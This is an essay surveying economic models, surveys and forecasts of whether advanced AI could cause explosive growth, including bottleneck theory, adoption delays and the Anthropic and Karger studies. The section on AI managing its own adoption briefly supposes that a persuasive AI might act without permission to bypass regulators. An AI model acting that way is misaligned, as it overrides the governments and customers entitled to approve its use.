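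Tasks in the economy are complements, so the ones that only people can do hold back growth. But Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this effect was weaker than they had expected. With the model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it has automated between 50% and 70%.

They then added several obstacles at once. Developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and workers who lost their jobs never moved to other tasks. Growth was still 12% at 40% automation and became explosive at around full automation.

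Much of this depends on how quickly tasks are automated. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, unlimited free AI labour on 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold, if tasks can replace one another as easily as GATE assumes. That is growth of about 20% a year if the increase is spread over five years, or 3% a year over thirty. This calculation leaves out the extra investment that GATE includes, but it shows that the same degree of automation could produce a boom or be barely noticeable.

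Change comes fast in GATE partly because the model's planner invests so much. The optimal AI investment in the model for 2025 was $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for the Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner could justify a huge investment. They can't fully explain why actual investors spend so much less, and acknowledge that those investors may know something the model leaves out.

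The default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model gave economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. *GATE* (2025), the launch announcement, reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, with gains arriving over roughly a decade. Epoch AI does not present the model's results as forecasts and advises users to trust its general patterns more than its numbers.

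In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of chips and software, but objected that it assumes the relationship between human and AI work never changes. AI that assists an experienced lawyer today might later replace or supervise her. Golub also wanted more discussion of the new tasks that people might take up as AI automates the old ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, thought the GATE model's projections were far too conservative. As far as he could tell, the model effectively left out AI that was much faster or better than people, which might speed up the construction of chip factories or even find another way to make chips. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the one he considered most likely. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on non-AI technology, which would raise growth further.

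However, GATE's omissions that matter most for a sudden takeoff make growth arrive faster in the model. It assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots, and that firms learn to use it without delay. It is therefore some evidence that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent explosive growth, but almost no evidence that such growth would quickly follow a jump in capability.

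### How likely is explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They weighed the arguments for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services made by people. They found that many of the objections lacked numbers. A shortage of energy would eventually stop growth, for example, but someone who thinks it would prevent 30% growth has to show that the limit is close.

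They also warn against putting much confidence in the figure. Growth models fit the past fairly well, but no country has ever been able to manufacture its workforce. In his 2021 report, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. The difference between 30% and 50% is small compared with the uncertainty about how far the models apply.

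Someone could accept Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth by 2100, still doubt a sudden change, and so take Moll's side of the bet. If the chance of explosive growth beginning were the same every year until it began, a 50% chance by 2100 would mean only about a 6% chance by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side of the bet makes sense only if the chance of 15% growth in the United States by then is above 20%. But that growth threshold is lower than the one for explosive growth and applies to a single rich country, and people who expect AGI soon would put much more of the probability in the next few years.

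## Why might even a large jump reach the economy gradually?

In June 2026 the investor Sarah Guo suggested that a fast takeoff followed by slow diffusion would look less abrupt in the economy. Chris Painter of METR replied that a real superintelligence would overcome the physical limits that slow technology down. They disagreed about the delays after a capability takeoff, and neither questioned the takeoff itself. On Guo's view, the delays come from factories, laws and customers, and will remain however capable the AI is. Painter's reply implies that the delays will shrink, because they come from the limited abilities of the people who now build the factories and persuade the customers, and something more capable could do that work.

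### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Some economists expect gradual change even though they are as impressed by AI as people in the industry. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still think growth of more than 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll has also bet money against 15% growth by the end of 2033.

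They accept that growth theory allows an explosion, and that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers will produce one. Their complaint is that such models quietly assume five things:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
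- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas say all five conditions have to hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But they aren't independent, since AI that could automate work everywhere could probably automate a lot of research too. Not every condition is strictly necessary either, because a big enough one-off gain could push growth above 10% for several years without an explosion in research.

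They also advise people to think about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year, which sounds modest only because people underestimate compounding. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Allowing for delays is a good check on careless forecasts, but as Moll and Imas point out, a slow start means growth must be faster later to reach the same output by the same date. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 requires growth of 6.1% a year over the remaining ten. A tenfold rise would require almost 25% a year. Anyone who expects both long delays and a world made enormously richer by AI by a given date is predicting a fairly sudden economic takeoff once the delays end.

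### Weak links

Several of these doubts depend on bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate, because the tasks that are hard to improve take up a growing share of spending. The same can happen when AI automates research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these hard-to-improve tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

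Suppose that AI becomes able to do, in any quantity and for nothing, tasks that now account for 30% of output. The elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the rest is 0.5, and the people and machines doing the rest carry on exactly as before. If output starts at 1, it is now

*Y* = 1 / (0.3/*q* + 0.7)

where *q* is the quantity of the automated tasks, which also starts at 1. Doubling *q* raises output by 18%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 37%. As *q* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches 1/0.7, or 1.43. It rises by 43% and stops, because no amount of free legal research or bookkeeping will put a roof on a house.

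For any share *s* of output and any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's formula for the maximum gain is

new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of output that AI can produce without limit | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive programmers would raise output by only about 2% or less. Jones and Tonetti also consider an AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. The effect depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, it more than triples.

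The evidence favours a low value. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. Computing provides further evidence. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If extra computing were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have risen.

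#### How big a gain, and how fast?

The example understates the gain because it holds all other inputs fixed. The people whose work AI takes over would eventually move to other work. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would grow by a factor of (1/0.7)², or roughly double. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same reasoning to get a 100-fold gain from automating 90% of tasks.

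| Time the gain takes to arrive | Extra growth per year, other inputs fixed | Extra growth per year, if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 104% |
| 3 years | 12.6% | 26.8% |
| 10 years | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| 30 years | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Bottlenecks limit the size of the gain from AI, but how fast it arrives depends on how quickly the technology spreads. The same AI could therefore cause the fastest growth any country has recorded or an improvement so gradual that economists argue about it for decades. To lift annual growth from 2% to 15%, the smaller gain would have to arrive within about three years and the larger within about six. Most of the difference between the two gains would also come only after people changed jobs, and a paralegal cannot retrain as an electrician in a few months.

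Weak links also delay the largest gains from automation until the end. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth speeds up a great deal only once the vast majority of weak links have gone. So the theory predicts a long wait, and then quite possibly a sharp acceleration. If some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia, can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

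#### Fifty years or fifteen?

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving relative to workers by 3.6 percentage points a year, the pace across American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had never changed. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year relative to workers. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

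Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. In this case, however, both sides accept the bottlenecks but disagree about how long they will last.

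Even with strong weak links, growth in the faster simulation reaches double digits within Moll and Imas's 15 years, which counts against their argument. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy has not been on that path.

There are other reasons to be cautious about both simulations. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how much work firms had already automated, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have been improving only 0.1 points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

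Both simulations also leave out any sudden jump in AI. Jones and Tonetti prove that when technology improves smoothly, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. A firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it saves nothing at first, and the gain builds up as the machine improves. After a sudden jump, the machine might cost a tenth as much as the worker on the first day it is available. Some of the slowness in their results therefore comes from assuming that the jump Guo and Painter were discussing doesn't happen.

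### How long does adoption take?

History supports Guo's doubts about fast, economy-wide automation. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, notes that factories began using electricity in the 1890s, but it didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another twenty years. Telephone companies took almost a century to replace their hand-operated switchboards.

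National statistics moved just as slowly. Sam Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one change of trend in American productivity in 130 years, around 1930, some four decades after the first electric factories. In Britain he found one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830, about seventy years after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per head grew by well under 1% a year during most of those seventy years. Growth figures did not exist at the time, but even with them, people could have missed the Industrial Revolution.

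The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, so this average is a poor forecast for AI. The average also includes many poor countries, but AI could greatly change world growth by transforming only a few rich ones.

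Philippon's work suggests another way a boom might fade. He thinks productivity rises by a roughly constant *amount* each year, not a constant percentage, and that a great invention raises that amount. Suppose productivity is 100 and has been rising by 2 a year, and AI raises this to 6. Growth jumps from 2% to 6%. Twenty years later productivity is 220, and the same 6 units are growth of only 2.7%. Hammond also expects AI to bring a temporary speed-up, though possibly a dramatic one. But the annual amount stays roughly constant only between rare breaks, so the pattern leaves open the main question of how large the next break will be.

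#### What AI's own record shows

People have adopted AI far faster than they adopted electricity, but profits from it have come more slowly. According to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign that AI is raising profit margins outside the technology industry. Banks, hospitals and drug companies have to redesign their processes and satisfy privacy rules before they can benefit. He warns that many AI shares will fall painfully if the gains take five years instead of five months.

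A powerful technology can be changing how firms work before it raises their profits. Erik Brynjolfsson, who runs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes the usual path as a J-curve. A firm that adopts such a technology first spends heavily on retraining staff and reorganising work, so its measured productivity stalls or dips, and the benefits come later. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson thinks the American economy is now entering this "harvest phase", after productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. But one good year is weak evidence, and his own lab's tracker still graded productivity growth as neutral in July.

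AI should spread fastest in software, because programmers are comfortable with new tools, their product is digital, and apps don't need planning permission. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

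This looks very like a weak link. Taking the 180% at face value and setting σ at 0.5, the figures are consistent with writing code being about 36% of the work of releasing software, with the rest made up of tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. Even unlimited free code would then raise releases by only 56%. AI may well take over those other tasks too, and coding agents have improved quickly, so the ratio could change within a year or two. Still, if more than twice as much code produces less than a third more software, and no matching rise in downloads, it would be surprising if hospitals were better at turning faster work on some tasks into more output.

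The best reply is that AI doesn't have to automate everything at once, as Potlogea and Ho's results suggest, though their model leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI. Rinehart overstates the opposing case when he writes that explosive growth requires frictionless adoption, with instant permits and firms that switch immediately. On the arithmetic above, 15% growth is compatible with a delay of a few years, but not a few decades.

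### What would people spend the money on?

AI could make some things almost free without making people much richer, if they then spend their money on other things. Moll and Imas list products that could hold growth back: those that depend on messy jobs, those people value for the human contact, and those that need scarce physical inputs.

The Korea Times column *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies. Even if AI doubled productivity in all of them, total output would rise by only 20%, while care for children and the elderly, construction and hospitality carried on much as before. Under the weak-links formula, with σ at 0.5 and other inputs fixed, doubling the output of a fifth of the economy raises the total by only 11%.

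Hammond gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington pay people $17.47 an hour plus tips to do it, several times the average wage in India. Washington customers are rich enough to pay for a person, and cafés have to match what their staff could earn elsewhere. As AI makes people richer, they may spend more of their income on services like this, where productivity hardly rises from one decade to the next.

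On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas and Trammell discussed the obvious reply, that only humans care whether a human makes the coffee. An economy of robots, mines and chip factories selling to each other could keep growing by itself while human services became a shrinking share of the total. If so, the preference for human baristas would protect baristas' jobs without slowing growth very much.

This reply works only if the industrial sector can expand without running short of its own inputs. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Damon Binder, a physicist by training who argues that AGI would set off an "industrial explosion". Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on a forum, thought Binder had shown that such an explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. The same is true of much of this literature. People's preference for being served by humans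 looks like a weak obstacle to such an explosion in the long run, but a stronger one over the next 15 years, while most output still goes to human households.

#### Who would buy it, and who would invest?

Hammond argues that if most income went to the owners of machines and they spent all of it on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The result would resemble the empty apartment blocks of China's ghost cities. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes the related criticism that nearly all studies of AI focus on how much it will raise productivity, and very few on what the extra productivity will be for.

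Hammond also points out that governments and central banks can usually make up a temporary shortage of spending by cutting taxes or interest rates, or by sending people money. If they do, a shortage of demand is a reason to expect uneven growth more than permanently slow growth.

Companies are already investing on a scale that makes sense only if they expect a great deal of growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from this spending the growth that would justify it. They estimate long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, and between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030. Firms therefore seem willing to invest, but 7% is closer to Moll and Imas's baseline than to 15%, the range for 2030 is very wide, and the companies may be wrong about growth.

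#### Could hackers undo the gains?

Bottlenecks also make an economy fragile. Jones points out that when every link matters, breaking one can do a lot of damage, so weak links may bring the harms of AI sooner even though they delay its benefits. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone break into the financial system years before it added much to growth.

However, attacks would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down. Suppose output would otherwise grow by 15% a year, and attacks start to destroy 5% of it every year. Growth falls to about 9% in the first year, then returns to 15% from a lower base, because the same share is lost each year. The larger danger to growth is probably that one disaster could lead banks, power companies and regulators to keep AI out for years.

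### Research that has to wait for results

Moll and Imas's remaining assumption is that automated research would make technology advance explosively. Sudden-takeoff models depend mainly on this feedback from research to growth, but an AI that is very good at thinking may still have to wait for experiments.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on this. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, treats intelligence as the ability to choose which idea to test. With probability β, a researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of all the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

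β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose one idea in ten would work and each test takes a year. An ordinary scientist with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests and waits an average of 5.3 years for a success. A superintelligent scientist with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and waits 1.1 years. The superintelligent scientist is almost five times as fast, which would transform medicine. But even a scientist who always picked an idea that works would have to wait a year for each result. The speedup also never exceeds the ratio of the two values of β, here nine, however rare good ideas are.

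In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser of ideas took about 95 times as long to finish in a physical field as in a digital one, mostly because Luuk set physical tests to take 100 times as long. The result therefore illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it. The ceiling of nine also depends on an assumption about how often ordinary scientists pick the best idea. If they did so only 0.9% of the time, the ceiling would be 100.

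Two other features of the model make progress look slower than it might be. The agent tests one idea at a time, whereas a company with money can run thousands of tests at once, within the limits that Trammell describes. The model also fixes the length of a test, but a clever researcher might find a blood marker that predicts in a week what a clinical trial would show in three years. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck largely doesn't apply to purely digital fields.

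Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not people with ideas. On this view, a digital researcher whose ideas were no better than those of the best human would not be worth running, because the same chips could run experiments instead. This objection weakens considerably once the digital researcher's ideas are better, which the article expects to happen eventually.

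Outside computing, ideas also keep getting harder to find. Hammond cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. People who expect an explosion already include this in their models, and answer that AI could double research effort in much less than 13 years.

### When AI does the adopting

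Painter's reply to Guo applies to nearly all of this evidence. People had to redesign factories to use electricity and persuade farmers to buy tractors. If a superintelligence could manage its own introduction, past delays may be a poor guide to how long it would take.

AI could shorten some stages of adoption more than others. Suppose an industry would need 30 years to adopt a new way of working: 12 to plan the reorganisation, 10 to build the equipment, and 8 to get permission and win customers' trust. For simplicity, the stages follow one another. AI then makes the planning a hundred times faster and the building four times faster, but doesn't shorten the last stage.

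The total falls from 30 years to about 10.6, of which 8 are spent waiting for regulators and customers. If the whole economy were like this, the gain in the 30% example would add 3.4 percentage points to annual growth with other inputs fixed, or 7 if displaced workers moved smoothly into other jobs. Adding ordinary growth of 2% gives between 5% and 9% a year, which would be extraordinary but still below the 10% that Moll and Imas consider very unlikely.

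If gaining permission and trust took two years instead of eight, the total would be about 4.6 years. The extra growth would then be between 8% and 17% a year, and the higher figure would be enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet.

Luuk's simulations show the same effect. When some steps had to wait for authorisation, a superintelligent agent's advantage in a digital field fell from 8.6 times an ordinary agent's speed to 2.8 times. The advantage shrinks because the same delay adds proportionally more time to the faster agent's work than to the ordinary agent's, which would take years even without the delay.

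So a sufficiently capable AI could overcome most of the physical delays, as Painter says, and the economy could still change only about as fast as governments and customers allowed. But a country that feared falling behind its rivals might cut its approval times from years to weeks, and an AI that was good at persuasion might win people's trust quickly, or act without permission. Even then, building the first generation of robots and power stations would take some years. For an economy that starts with today's equipment, Guo's prediction is the safer one for the first few years after a jump. It becomes much less safe once automated factories can build more of themselves, because AI will by then have removed many of the weak links, and removing each further one will add more to output than removing the one before.

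## What do economists and forecasters expect if AI capability leaps?

Economists mostly share Guo's expectation that even a large jump in AI would affect the economy slowly. The best evidence is a long survey about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast growth if AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected 3.3% a year for 2025–29 and 3.5% for 2045–49. Both figures are about one percentage point above the same economists' overall forecasts, but far below the usual thresholds for an economic takeoff.

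The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample consisted of 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The researchers found economists through publications on AI or growth, conference programmes and the staff lists of leading departments. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of those invited are in the final sample.

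The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished it, although the pay was $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the results little, but no weighting can correct for whatever makes someone willing to answer such a long questionnaire about AI.

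### The same AI for everyone

The survey describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- *Slow*: AI reviews research literature as well as a capable doctoral student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate*: AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could drive.
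- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It squeezes years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe AI's capabilities rather than its adoption, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation, social norms and difficulty fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. The rapid scenario is therefore a capability takeoff, or something close to one, and the growth forecasts measure how much people expect it to affect the economy.

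On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting those forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their median unconditional forecast.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | Range for 2045–49, if rapid |
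|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The last column runs from the typical 10th-percentile forecast to the typical 90th-percentile forecast. The median economist therefore saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

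Even the overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than those of most official and private forecasters, who expect about 2% for 2025–29. The extra percentage point of growth a year on the rapid path would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast. But even with machines that could do most of what people do, the economists predicted slower growth than in the post-war boom, when the United States grew by 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973.

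The economists most often explained their forecasts by citing slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also cited ageing, trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. They expected adoption to be slow even in the rapid scenario, in which AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

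That is hard to believe of a technology as cheap and reliable as a person. A firm that left most of its work unassisted would give its competitors a large advantage, and they would have two decades to use it. Perhaps some respondents didn't fully accept the premise. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, describes something similar in *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026). After two years of work on the economics of AI, he realised he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. Once he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas".

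Karger and colleagues offer another explanation: respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth figures that the survey displayed prominently. They also compared their results with those of a separate expert panel from February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

### Do people disagree about the AI or about the economy?

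If one economist predicts 2% growth and another predicts 5%, they might disagree about how capable AI will become or about how a given level of capability will affect growth. Karger and colleagues tried to measure, in four steps, how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

1. *Turn each person's answers into a curve.* Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast for growth, once overall and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.
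2. *Work out the missing curve.* They had not asked for low and high forecasts in the other two scenarios. But an economist's overall curve must be a blend of the rapid curve and a curve for everything else, in proportion to the probabilities she gave. Knowing the blend and one ingredient, they could calculate the other, a single curve for "slow or moderate".
3. *Pool everyone.* They combined all the economists' curves and measured the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
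4. *Split the variance.* Some of it comes from differences between scenarios and some from the range of outcomes within each. They then divided each part again, into the doubts of individual economists and the differences between one economist and another.

| What makes the growth forecasts vary | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
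| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the growth forecasts is uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect growth. The forecasts of employment, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality follow the same pattern.

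Economists' disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress explains little of the difference between their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in that probability changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. Growth forecasts within the rapid scenario vary far more. A quarter of economists put growth there at 2.9% or below, and a quarter at 4.5% or above.

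The figure is small partly because economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. Among people who expected powerful AI to raise growth to 30%, the same disagreement about its likelihood would matter a great deal.

There are other reasons to treat the split with caution. The slow and moderate scenarios share one curve, so if one economist expects slow progress and another moderate, the method counts their difference as one about economics. Economists were most divided over which of these two to expect, but the choice moves growth by only about 0.6 points, so it probably accounts for at most about a tenth of the disagreement within scenarios. A larger problem is that "slow or moderate" carries 86% of the weight, and much of the disagreement about growth there may concern trade, ageing and immigration, and have little to do with highly capable AI.

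Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. One economist might have imagined AI that only just meets the description, while another might have imagined AI that far exceeds it. Those who departed from the description tended to do so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so the researchers doubt that this explains much.

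#### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", and the published forecasts support his view. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them, with estimates of the extra growth from AI ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cut labour costs on those tasks by an average of 27%, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points *a year*, almost ten times as much. Korinek and a co-author assumed instead that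 AI could do every task within 20 years, and in their model growth reached about 18% a year. The highest figure is from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

An economist who starts from 4.6% of tasks will get a very different answer from one who starts from all of them, even if they agree on every equation, and to that extent Cunningham is right. But Acemoglu's 4.6% is only partly an estimate of what AI can do. It multiplies the 20% of tasks AI could do by the 23% of those that would be profitable to automate, and the second figure depends on firms and costs. The list also mixes forecasts of one country's productivity with forecasts of world output, over different periods, so the range from 0.07 to 30 exaggerates how much the forecasters disagree.

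The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Published models make different assumptions about AI, which explains much of the gap between their results. Survey respondents all had to assume the same AI, but the economists among them still disagreed. Persuading sceptics that very capable AI is coming would therefore resolve less of the disagreement than many people in the industry think.

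### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for the American economy up to the start of 2030, instead of collecting people's forecasts. Anthropic published the paper in September. Anton Korinek is at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia, and Charles Jones did much of the economic research on weak links.

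Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people think AI will be enormously important, and also if they think the damage will be manageable. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, Moll and Cunningham, commented on a draft, but the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

The model treats capability and adoption separately. Capability is the share of the economy's work, weighted by wages, that AI can affect, and adoption is how often people use AI for that work. Multiplying them gives the share of all work done with AI, which was only 1.4% in mid-2026 (14% times 10%).

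| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the last twelve months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
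| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so the middle column is not Anthropic's central forecast, and the three together are not a range that probably contains the true outcome. *What will our economic future look like?*, an Anthropic web page where readers can try their own assumptions, reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

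In the extreme case, GDP is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same in total because nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Pay in cognitive jobs such as management, sales and office work is 11.5% lower than without AI, while other workers earn 34% more because their labour has become scarce.

Growth of 15.4% would also win MacAskill's side its bet, but it would not by itself show that a lasting economic takeoff had begun. The model leaves out most of the feedback from AI to research, and in the extreme scenario faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. The growth comes almost entirely from people handing work to AI very quickly, which can't continue once AI has taken over most cognitive work. The model stops in 2030, before another source of growth could replace it. Several reviewers thought the model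 underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. If they are right, growth could stay high for longer.

#### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 through the polling firm Morning Consult. They asked when AI will match skilled professionals at eight cognitive tasks, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs.

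Respondents disagreed widely. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would. Around 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and growth of 5.3%. This is close to the substantial scenario, and the growth rate is slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5%. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, so the median leaves out more than two-thirds of the sample. Nobody in the survey predicted 5.3% growth directly; the model calculated it from their opinions about AI.

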